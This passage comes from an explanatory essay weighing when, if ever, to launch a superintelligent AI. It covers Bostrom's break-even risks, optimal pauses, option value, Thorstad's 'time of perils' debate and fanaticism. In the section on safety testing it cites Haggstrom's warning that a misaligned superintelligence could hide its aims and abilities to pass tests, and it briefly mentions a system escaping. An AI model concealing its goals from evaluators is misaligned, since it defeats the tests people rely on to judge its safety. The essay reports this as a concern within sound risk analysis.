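In this calculation, p is the chance that everybody dies, a narrower outcome than loss of control. Bostrom points out that people might survive a hostile system, so the tolerable chance of building one could be even higher, perhaps as high as 100%. But survivors could also end up worse off than dead, and his model doesn't include that possibility.

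### If the years are fewer or count for less

If the system cures some diseases but leaves ageing alone, people might gain only 20 years. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Most of the difference between 33% and 97% therefore depends on a medical forecast.

Extra years may also lose value as they add up. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, even with a $10,000 bonus. He models this with a power function, in which the utility of x years is proportional to x^(1−γ). Based on studies in health economics, he takes γ = 0.26 as a typical value, with 0.15 and 0.35 as low and high alternatives. This γ applies to years of life and has no fixed relation to the γ for consumption.

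People may also care less about years simply because they are far off. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for only 32.6 years, and a life expectancy of 40 years counts for 18.2. The table gives the break-even probabilities from Bostrom's formulas for a choice between launching now and never launching.

| How years of life count | Success brings 1,400 years | Success brings 60 years |
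| --- | --- | --- |
| All equally | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| With diminishing value (γ = 0.26) | 92.8% | 25.9% |
| Discounted at 3% | 44.2% | 15.2% |
| Discounted at 3%, γ = 0.26 | 35.0% | 11.4% |
| The same, and life is twice as good after success | 61.1% | 47.0% |

Diminishing value at γ = 0.26 hardly changes the first figure, while an ordinary discount rate more than halves it. But 0.26 may be much too low. With that γ and no discounting, someone with 40 years left should accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for another 40 years, and I suspect very few would. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance has a γ of about 0.85, and would accept at most a 42% chance in return for 1,400 years. For someone who would accept at most 1% for the extra 40 years, the most they would accept for 1,400 years is 5%. All of these figures assume that one curve holds from a few decades to a millennium,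 which nobody has tested.

### How people trade years for other things

Recent surveys cover much smaller changes. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) surveyed 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries. Both the median and mean answers imply that people would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. On the simplest reading, a year in poverty is worth at most half an ordinary year. Someone whose poverty would end if the system worked could therefore gain a great deal even without a very long life. With only 20 extra years, making life twice as good raises the undiscounted limit from 33% to 67%.

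Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided questions about small risks of death, which people handle badly. They gave about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories that varied in income, age at death and other details, and asked which life they would want for themselves. People clearly preferred longer lives and higher incomes. But two people who saw the same pair agreed only 61% of the time, and people who saw a pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time. The ages at death ranged from 60 to 90. It would be rash to use answers like these to estimate the value of a person's 1,200th year of life.

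The value of a year also seems to depend on how close someone is to death. In *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2023) applied a model of lifetime choices to data on illness, mortality and medical spending. They found that sick adults would pay over twice as much as healthy ones per quality-adjusted life-year (a year weighted by health) to reduce their risk of dying. Bostrom cites an older study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses it to argue against the idea that a life is complete at about seventy.

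How much better life could become is harder to estimate. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, infer living standards from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. By this measure, an American's lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual utility functions for consumption imply roughly a doubling. A fivefold rise would make a large future improvement in the quality of life more plausible. However, if the right interest rate is four percentage points higher than theirs, the same method implies that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half.

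These studies support giving substantial weight to both extra years of life and better years. None of them shows whether people would risk everyone's death for a lifespan nobody has ever had.

### From whether to when

Besides launching now or never, people can delay the launch if safety research lowers the risk, although some of them will die in the meantime.

Let m be the yearly death rate without the system and k the yearly rate at which safety research lowers p. Suppose that life after success is so long that the years before it hardly count. All that matters to each person then is the chance of living to see a successful launch. After a wait of t years, this chance is

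e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀ × e^(−kt)),

where p₀ is the risk at the start. Each further year costs the people who die that year their share in a success, which is a loss of m × (1 − p). It also removes k × p of the AI risk. Waiting pays as long as the second amount is larger, so the best time to launch is when

**p = m / (m + k).**

A life expectancy of 40 years gives m = 2.5%. Let k be 30% and the starting risk 20%. At first, waiting removes AI risk at a rate of 6 percentage points a year and costs only 2 points a year. The two rates are equal when the risk has fallen to 0.025/0.325, or 7.7%, which takes about 3.2 years. (The rates are continuous, so a k of 30% means that the risk falls by about 26% over twelve months.)

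A person now alive has an 80% chance of benefiting if the launch happens today and an 85% chance if it happens after 3.2 years. After ten years the risk from AI would be down to 1%, but 22% of people would have died by then, so the chance of benefiting would be 77%.

Bostrom's own formula, which allows for the few deaths after a success, gives a best wait of 3.3 years instead of 3.2. With a 3% discount rate the best wait is 3.6 years, because people then put less weight on the centuries they hope to gain. If life after success is also twice as good, the wait falls to 1.9 years, and adding γ = 0.26 raises it to 2.8. In this example, at least, Bostrom is right that such refinements change the best date but not the general conclusion.

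Expecting a better life after a successful launch has a limited effect on when to launch. At a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life after success would not justify launching immediately at a 20% risk. Waiting about ten months for the risk to fall to 15.5% would still be better, because the delay raises the chance of getting that life.

Under the formula, it can also be best to launch when the risk is still high. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by only 5% a year, then in Bostrom's basic model it is best to wait about nine years and then launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting is less useful when safety research progresses slowly, so people who follow the rule accept more danger in that case. Never launching is best only if the starting risk is extremely high and hardly falls.

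### Whose deaths count as the cost of waiting

These answers depend heavily on the death rate m, and 2.5% is questionable. Bostrom derives it from a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, which assumes that everyone runs the same risk of dying every year, but most of the deaths will come decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If m is 0.75%, the best wait in the example is 7 years instead of 3.2, and the risk at launch is 2.4% instead of 7.7%. This rate is slightly too low, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but for waits of a few years it is much more accurate than 2.5%.

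Damon Binder set up a similar trade-off in 2021, in a model that Bostrom cites. Binder weighs the risk of launching a superintelligent system against the risk that civilisation ends for other reasons, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, before it has one. The formula is the same, but m is now the yearly chance of such an end. Individual deaths from old age no longer count, because civilisation survives them. The table sets m at 0.1% for illustration. Each cell gives the best wait from a starting risk of 20%, followed by the risk at launch.

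| Yearly fall in AI risk (k) | m = 2.5% | m = 0.75% | m = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | no wait, 20% | 8.5 years, 13% | 46 years, 2.0% |
| 10% | no wait, 20% | 10.5 years, 7.0% | 30 years, 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.2 years, 7.7% | 7.0 years, 2.4% | 14 years, 0.3% |
| 100% | 2.1 years, 2.4% | 3.3 years, 0.7% | 5.3 years, 0.1% |

Two people can therefore agree about the danger and how fast it is falling, yet one will want to launch today because they count deaths among people now alive, while the other will want to wait thirty years because they count only the end of civilisation. The middle column also shows, as Bostrom stresses, that the longest waits come when safety progress is fairly slow. Very fast progress soon removes most of the risk, and very slow progress reduces it too little to justify a long delay.

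People's own interests differ in the same way. If k is 30%, a very ill person with a 10% chance of dying each year should want a launch at any risk below 25%. A healthy 20-year-old should want to wait about 15 years, until the risk is around 0.2%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off brings the best date forward, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and can't wait as long. On the "full cup" view, which he rejects, the best date would move back, because the young would have the most to lose from an early launch.

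### A pause once the system exists

In the simple model, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would speed up sharply once researchers had the finished system, because they could study how it behaves, increase its abilities gradually, and use it to help with the safety work. He divides the time after that into a few weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the earlier pace, and a long period in which little improves.

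The timing rule shows why this favours a short pause. Rearranged, the rule is that waiting is worthwhile as long as k is greater than m × (1 − p)/p. With m at 2.5%, a 20% risk has to fall at a rate of only 10% a year to justify more waiting, but a 5% risk has to fall at nearly 48% a year. So as the risk shrinks, the work has to reduce it at a faster rate to justify more waiting, even though the work is likely to be slowing down.

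Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% when the system is ready, then falls at a yearly rate of 200% for six months and 50% after that. The best pause lasts about 16 months and reduces the risk at launch to 4.8%. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause also lasts months or a few years.

If people can also choose how quickly to reach the capability, he finds that it is often best to hurry through the earlier stage to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. This is the basis for the advice to be quick first and slow later, which depends heavily on people actually stopping at the critical moment. If they speed up development in the hope of a later pause and the pause never comes, the outcome is worse than under the original steady pace, provided that the time cut from the earlier stage would have reduced the risk.

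The best length for a pause also depends on changes in the death rate. If systems just short of superintelligence spread biological weapons or provoke a war, waiting becomes more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. A treatment for ageing would have the opposite effect. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for the AI risk to fall, and fewer of them would die than in ten years at today's rates.

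The launch date can depend on safety test results instead of being fixed in advance. In Bostrom's testing model, the starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. Leaving aside the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average to 20% and a second pass lowers it to 12%, while a single failure raises it from 50% to 80%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. If the system turns out not to be very dangerous, the launch usually comes within a year or two.

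The model's weak point is its assumption that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to its danger. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligent system may understand its situation well enough to hide its aims and abilities. If a dangerous system is as likely to pass as a safe one, a pass leaves the average at 50%, and people who believe the model's figure of 20% may launch far too early. For Bostrom, the value of tests also depends on whether the people in charge would act on the results.

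### When the benefit of launching is growth

People lose something different by waiting if AI's main benefit is faster growth. In a 2024 post that extends Jones's model, Houlden first corrected an assumption that favours AI. In Jones's year-by-year version, the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off. If it instead keeps growing at 2% a year, people have less reason to keep running a dangerous AI. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction falls from 31% to 14%.

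Houlden then looked at a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. He assumed the pause would lower the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised total welfare only when utility curved weakly and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. Welfare rose by 3.27% in the best case and fell by around 0.4% in the worst. The losses come from discounting, because a pause delays all the benefits of growth.

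He also let people choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year they waited. In the original results, some cases justified pauses of 5 or 13 years, and many justified none. In August 2025 Houlden announced an error in the code, which had stopped at a date that was better than nearby dates without checking whether a much longer pause would be better still. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases where the post had recommended no pause. The original table is therefore poor evidence that pauses are seldom worthwhile.

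In these models, the risk is known and falls predictably over time. Houlden suggests that a pause may be worth more if people don't know whether the AI is dangerous but could find out, because extinction is irreversible.

### Waiting in order to learn

Economists worked out this idea in the 1970s for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that an irreversible step has an easily missed drawback when better information is on the way, because whoever takes it gives up the chance to use that information. The value of keeping this chance is called option value, and it matters even to someone who cares only about expected value and has no dislike of risk.

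Take again the system that would double the value of the future if it is safe and destroy everything if it isn't, with its break-even probability of 50%. Now suppose that a delay costing 5% of the future's value would settle whether the system is safe. People who wait will launch a safe system and keep the baseline if it is dangerous, so waiting is worth

0.95 × [2 × (1 − p) + p].

When p is above 9.5%, this is more than the 2 × (1 − p) from launching immediately. The prospect of learning has therefore lowered the acceptable risk of an immediate launch from 50% to 9.5%, although the values of success and failure have not changed.

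The effect is weaker in Bostrom's setting if people can respond to bad news only by abandoning the system. Suppose again that success means 1,400 years of life instead of 40, and that waiting one year, during which 2.5% of people die, would reveal for certain whether the system is deadly. Waiting is then better than launching at once only if the risk is above about 46%. Most of the people who wait would have been safe anyway, and those who learn that the system is deadly get only their ordinary 40 years. But if researchers could repair a dangerous system within five more years, waiting would be better at any risk above 2.7%. The value of waiting therefore depends more on what people can do after bad news than on how certain the news is.

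Bostrom would answer the usual argument from irreversibility by pointing out that deaths during a delay are irreversible too, which makes this case different from that of a valley that will still be there next year. But waiting a year before launching means losing the share of the population that dies that year, a much smaller loss than launching a deadly system, which would kill everyone and end any chance to correct the mistake.

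Launching can also be gradual. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that different sectors of the economy can adopt at different times. It raises productivity but may cause a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to stop using it. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy in their model is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

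Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly if it would bring faster growth. This happens when the possible damage is proportional to the technology's productivity. Firms adopt such a technology too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage.

Gradual adoption is a sensible response to the risk of losing control as firms and governments hand over one decision after another to AI. It helps much less if limited use reveals little about what would happen at full scale, or if one laboratory's system could escape and kill everyone before most sectors had adopted AI. Bostrom expects his main conclusions about a single launch to hold for a gradual process too, but he hasn't modeled that process.

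### Objections to the life-expectancy argument

Like Jones's model, Bostrom's calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Choosing who dies is different from exposing everyone to the same danger. But killing 97% of people would leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about humanity's survival has a reason to think Bostrom's gamble is worse.

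Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that he is examining one set of considerations at a time, and that the value of future generations needs its own analysis. This is a fair way to do philosophy, but it means his dates can't be the best ones for someone who gives future people more than a very small weight. Such a person has reason to move from the left of the table above towards the right, where the waits last decades unless safety research is fast.

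People now alive also want things besides their own survival, such as for their grandchildren to grow up, for humanity to continue, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks care for others roughly cancels out, because old people who love their grandchildren may prefer a later launch than their own health would suggest, and young people who love their grandparents may prefer an earlier one. Haggstrom objects that this covers only affection between people who already exist. He is alive now and cares about future generations, but the model leaves that preference out. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would answer with an obscenity rather than name even 1%.

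He offers no survey to back this up, and people sometimes reject a trade-off posed as a strange question but accept similar ones in practice. Patients agree to dangerous operations, but usually when they are already ill, and the operation doesn't endanger their families. The surgery comparison fits an elderly patient without children much better than a healthy 30-year-old parent.

People also disagree about whether a safe superintelligence would deliver the promised years. Suppose it has only a 10% chance of giving the average person 1,400 years and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40. The average is then 176 years, and the limit falls from 97% to 77%. With γ = 0.26, the limit is 56%. If the chance is 1%, the limits are 25% and 11% respectively. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. That is reasonable if medicine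 succeeds completely, but it doesn't make complete success likely. The treatments would also have to reach billions of people.

Ordinary medical progress might bring some of the same gains in lifespan without superintelligence. If it had a 20% chance of giving the average person the 1,400 years, life expectancy without the system would be 312 years, and the limit would fall to 78%. Bostrom considers an early breakthrough against ageing as a separate scenario but doesn't assign it a probability. His main results therefore depend on the assumption that only superintelligence can greatly extend lives.

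The case for waiting depends on whether people would use the time well, which is uncertain. Houlden points out that a pause without investment in safety research is unlikely to make anything safer. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, or push the work into secret military programmes. Computing power could build up during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He is least worried about a leading company using part of its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his models.

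In the model, a badly run pause is one with a low k. With k at 5% a year and m at 0.75%, a pause is worthwhile until the risk falls to 13%, so if the danger is great, waiting can be justified even when the time is used poorly. A pause that raises the risk can't be justified this way, however long it lasts. Bostrom's list shows that this could happen, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is, and he only briefly mentions the possible benefits of calling for a pause, such as more money for safety research.

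Haggstrom's sharpest complaint is that Bostrom has prepared a retreat from a bold claim to a modest one. Haggstrom expects readers to conclude that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can reply that he only worked out what follows from one moral view. Haggstrom also finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent, since he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a step.

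The paper's disclaimers are clear, and its subtitle restricts it to existing people. But the abstract presents surgery as the right comparison for developing superintelligence, without adding that the comparison is no longer a good one for people who also care whether humanity continues. The calculation shows that a long enough life can outweigh a very large risk for someone who cares only about their own years of life, discounts later years little and trusts the medical forecast.

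## Future generations and tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Bostrom's argument for an early launch counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. More than twenty years earlier, he had concluded that if everyone who might ever live counts equally, safety matters enormously and speed hardly at all. The stakes in that earlier argument are large enough to justify extreme caution, but with a different baseline they justify almost any gamble. Many philosophers also doubt that a tiny chance of something enormous should outweigh a large and certain good.

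### Ten trillion stars

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives people forgo by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. A century's delay would then mean about 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion for each second of delay. Bostrom's estimate is much larger if minds can run on computers. He supposes that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10^17, so a century's delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives.

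This looks like an argument for haste. But galaxies last for billions of years. A year's delay uses up only a billionth of a billion-year future, while extinction forfeits all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 1% of a billion years, or ten million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. (Later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the cost of extinction, although Bostrom meant the cost of delay. The reference entry *astronomical waste* offers "astronomical stakes" as a clearer name for what extinction would cost.)

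The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living and that their value adds up, so that a happy life doesn't count for less because many others exist. It also assumes that it doesn't matter much when a life takes place, that people who will never exist if we go extinct still count, contrary to the person-affecting view, and that we should choose by expected value.

Bostrom thinks the premises about adding up value and about timing can be relaxed somewhat. The timing premise can't be relaxed much. At a discount rate of 3% a year, anything 1,000 years away counts for about a ten-trillionth of its value, which cancels the advantage of having ten trillion stars. The supercluster is many millions of light years across, so nobody could settle it that soon.

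For someone who accepts all the premises, the timing rule from the previous section gives very different dates, because m, the share of the good that people lose by waiting a year, is only a billionth. If the risk again starts at 20% and safety research lowers it at a rate of 30% a year, the best wait is 60 years instead of 3.2, and people should launch when the risk is about 1 in 300 million. If research lowers the risk at only 5% a year, the best wait is about 320 years and the risk at launch is 1 in 50 million. Someone who reasons this way can therefore arrive at acceptable risks far below one in a million without any special dislike of risk.

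These figures assume that nothing else threatens civilisation in the meantime. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year, and a successful launch would remove them, the answer is to wait 14 years and launch at a risk of 0.3%, as in the table based on Binder's model. The size of the future no longer affects the launch date, because the other dangers would destroy the same future that a failed launch would.

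### When a vast prize favours the gamble

Suppose that reaching this enormous future is all that matters. Let V be its value, p the chance that launching the system forfeits it, and q the chance that people would reach it without the system. Launching is worth (1 − p) × V and not launching is worth q × V, so launching is better when

**p < 1 − q.**

V cancels out, so the acceptable risk is just the chance that humanity would miss the vast future without this system, however many stars there are. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that humanity will get there without the system should accept at most a one-in-a-million risk. Someone who thinks humanity has only a 5% chance of getting there without it should accept a risk of up to 95%.

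If people would never leave Earth without the system, the calculation gives an absurd result. With a baseline of ten billion people on Earth for as long as the stars last, success multiplies the population by ten trillion, so B is 10^13 and the break-even probability is one minus one in ten trillion. A company that believed this could correctly calculate that risking eight billion lives on a system almost certain to kill everyone had positive expected value.

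Enormous losses have the opposite effect. If success would only double the value of life on Earth and losing control would mean extinction, the break-even probability is 50%. If losing control also carries a one-in-a-million chance that the system fills ten trillion star systems with lives as bad as ours are good, L becomes about −10 million and the break-even probability falls to about one in ten million. The result then depends almost entirely on a one-in-a-million probability that nobody can measure.

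### If later centuries are dangerous too

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts Bostrom's premises for the sake of argument and still disputes his conclusion. In *High risk, low reward* he begins with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r.

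The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose safety work removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v / r, which is the value of this century plus everything expected after it. The gain is therefore f × r × v / r, which equals f × v. A higher r means more danger to remove now but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. At a risk of 20%, cutting it by one percentage point is worth five years of civilisation at its present value, whereas Bostrom's figure was ten million years of a settled supercluster.

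Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to Bostrom by making each century worth more than the last. In the table, the value of a century stays constant, grows in proportion to the number of centuries, or grows with the square of that number. Each cell shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
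| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

People who spread out through space in all directions at a steady speed might achieve cubic growth. With a 20% risk, that would raise the figure to about 60 centuries, which is still far short of ten million years. Assuming that today's work lowers the risk in every future century doesn't help much either. At 20%, permanently removing a tenth of the risk is worth five ninths of a century, and removing nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

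A larger risk of extinction can also be worth taking if a later disaster is likely to cut the future short anyway, because there is less to lose. Suppose a new AI system offers a one-off benefit equal to the value of a century, but may cause extinction. If the future is otherwise worth four centuries, the break-even probability of extinction is 20%. If it is worth 999 centuries, the break-even probability is 0.1%.

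Thorstad says the best reply to his argument is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which many writers trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to handle that power, but if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 160 centuries, compared with 0.1 in the simple model. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the figure is only 3, because humanity would probably not survive to the safe period. Thorstad thinks there is too little evidence for the hypothesis.

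His critics answer that it doesn't need much. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. It also notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Nicholas Stern's extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If we find annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% equally believable, the average chance of surviving 10,000 years is 18%, about what a constant annual risk of 0.017% would give. That risk is close to the lower estimate because, over such a long period, almost all of the chance of survival comes from the low-risk scenario.

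The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Someone who gives the two-century version only a 1% chance and otherwise believes the simple model should still value removing a tenth of this century's risk at about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times Thorstad's figure. This is a strong reply to the simple model, though 1.7 centuries is far less than astronomical value. The conclusion also depends on an unlikely scenario in which the value is very large. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues separately that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing existential risk far below the leading estimates.

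Anyone who invokes the time of perils in a debate about AI also has to say what would end it. A well-controlled superintelligence is an obvious candidate, since it could help to prevent wars and pandemics. If nothing else would end the period, never launching is a poor choice, because with a 20% risk each century from other causes, civilisation has about a 1% chance of lasting another twenty centuries. The timing rule gives a more moderate answer. The risk from other causes is about 0.22% a year. If safety research lowers the remaining AI risk by 5% a year, people should launch when that risk reaches about 4%. If research lowers it by 30% a year, they should wait until it reaches 0.7%.

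### Double or nothing at 51%

Large stakes cause a further problem when people face the same gamble repeatedly. Suppose a bet doubles the value of the future with probability 51% and destroys everything otherwise. Its expected value is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the current value, so by that measure people should accept. If they win and are offered the same bet again, they should accept again, with twice as much at stake. After n rounds, the expected value is 1.02^n times the original value, but the chance that anything is left is only 0.51^n.

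| Rounds | Value of the future after winning every round | Chance of winning every round | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 in 706,000 | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 6 in 10^30 | 7.24 |

Someone who plans to play a hundred rounds will almost certainly destroy the world, yet the expected value of that plan is seven times that of never playing. One more round always raises the expected value, so there is no best time to stop, but someone who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

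Expected value gives no reason to refuse the first round that doesn't apply equally to a single bet. A single bet at 51% fits the earlier break-even formula with B = 2 and a risk slightly under 50%, so expected value favors taking it. To justify the natural reaction that such a person should have refused at the start, people need a different rule, or they must deny that the second doubling is worth twice as much as the first. If value has an upper limit, the doublings must eventually become impossible.

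Milder odds produce the same pattern more slowly. Suppose AI companies launch fifty systems one after another, and each makes the future 5% better if it works but has a 4% chance of ending everything. The break-even probability for each launch is 4.8%, so all fifty pass the test. The chance of surviving them all is 13%. Expected value rises by about half, but all of that value comes from the 13% of cases in which the future is about eleven times as good. A regulator who approves launches one at a time might never notice having accepted these combined odds.

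### Reckless, timid or intransitive

People can object to the 49% risk in the double-or-nothing bet. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) removes that objection by making each step almost free of risk.

A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. That seems an excellent trade, so she accepts. He keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999, and she keeps accepting. After about 700 trades, the chance has fallen to a half. She dies that night, after 50,000 trades, with a ticket that gives her less than a one in 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 years.

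Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket is plainly worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to resolve this conflict.

- **Recklessness.** For any sure good, however large, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better. Most philosophers now call this fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** At some point a slight fall in the probability of a good outweighs any increase in its size, however enormous.
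- **Intransitivity.** One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

The proof starts by assuming that timidity is false. Then whatever ticket the woman holds, some ticket that is slightly less likely to win is better. A finite number of such trades takes her from certainty to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness. Someone who accepts every trade but still prefers the first ticket to the last has intransitive preferences. They would pay to swap back, and could then make the same trades again.

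Timidity tempts most people because refusing some trade of a little more risk for a larger benefit sounds prudent. In *Summary*, Francis gives an everyday example of giving too much weight to a small risk, in which someone stays at home and runs out of toilet paper because a car might kill them on the way to the shops. A timid theory needn't forbid the walk to the shops, but it must imply that some small increase in risk isn't worth taking for any benefit, however large.

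The problem also arises with ordinary probabilities. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is close to the upper limit of how valuable a life can be. One coin toss gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The timid person may have to prefer the first toss, because the extra happy years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away.

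Under timidity, whether we should prevent a catastrophe on Earth can also depend, strangely, on what happened long ago in places we can't affect. If the total value of the universe has a limit, and happy civilisations in other galaxies have already brought it near that limit, then saving millions of people here adds almost no value.

Recklessness has its own problems, and infinite possibilities make them worse. Suppose our descendants are nearly certain that nobody can create infinite value. They can use their resources to build an excellent finite society or to search for infinite value. The reckless would keep searching. Every failure would make success less likely, but they would prefer any chance above zero to any finite society. The reckless also prefer some gambles to every one of those gambles' possible results. Whoever takes such a gamble will be disappointed whatever happens, and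 would want to exchange the result for another try.

Maximizing expected value is reckless when value has no upper limit, but maximizing expected utility is timid when utility has a ceiling, as it does in Jones's models with γ above 1. Buchak's risk-weighted rule does not avoid this problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that it is also reckless unless utility has a ceiling.

### Arguments for and against fanaticism

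Few philosophers have defended fanaticism for its own sake. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) does so with an example about charity. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into a speculative kind of computing, which has a tiny chance of eventually creating infinitely many blissful lives. The fanatic funds the research, even if the chance is only 1 in 10^100.

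Wilkinson concedes that this is counterintuitive but thinks we should put little trust in our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a fair point about people's ability to tell tiny probabilities apart, but it is less effective against someone who understands that 1 in 10^100 is almost nothing and for that reason refuses to let a person die for such a chance.

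Wilkinson's most ambitious argument relies on our uncertainty about the remote past, such as how many people in the ancient Indus Valley lived well. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and judges that a certain long shot is no better than a safe option. Wilkinson shows that, with enough uncertainty of the right kind about the Indus Valley, the long shot can give a better chance of reaching at least each possible level of total value in the world. The person then has to prefer the long shot. But if they first learned exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, they would again judge the long shot no better, *whatever they learned*. Wilkinson finds it more absurd than fanaticism that they must now reject a conclusion they know they would reach after years of research.

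Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics have the same problem. Wilkinson's argument relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Fanatics violate this principle too. They rank some gambles above every result those gambles could have, so there are pairs of such gambles in which one is better now but would not be better once we learned its result, whatever it was. The premises of Wilkinson's argument therefore contradict each other.

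Russell finds a similar flaw in the argument from distant galaxies, which assumes that if one option is better than another here, it stays better when we add the same uncertain events far away. In lottery W, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The result is 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but give one life fewer for each outcome, so W is better than either. It should follow that W here and W again in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

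But X and Y can depend on the same tosses as W, plus one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives twice W's result minus one. If it lands tails, the two results are swapped. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, and together they always give twice W's result. The combination that was supposed to be worse therefore produces the same number of lives as the other in every case. If only the number of lives matters, the principle about distant events can't hold in general.

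Russell shows that weaker versions of both principles, such as versions limited to gambles with finitely many results, still support fanaticism. But the reasons for believing the weaker versions are equally reasons for believing the full ones, which are inconsistent with fanaticism. He doesn't claim to know which side is right, but his result removes one of fanaticism's main attractions, which was that it seemed to follow from simple, general principles while its rivals needed awkward exceptions.

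### Ignoring very small probabilities

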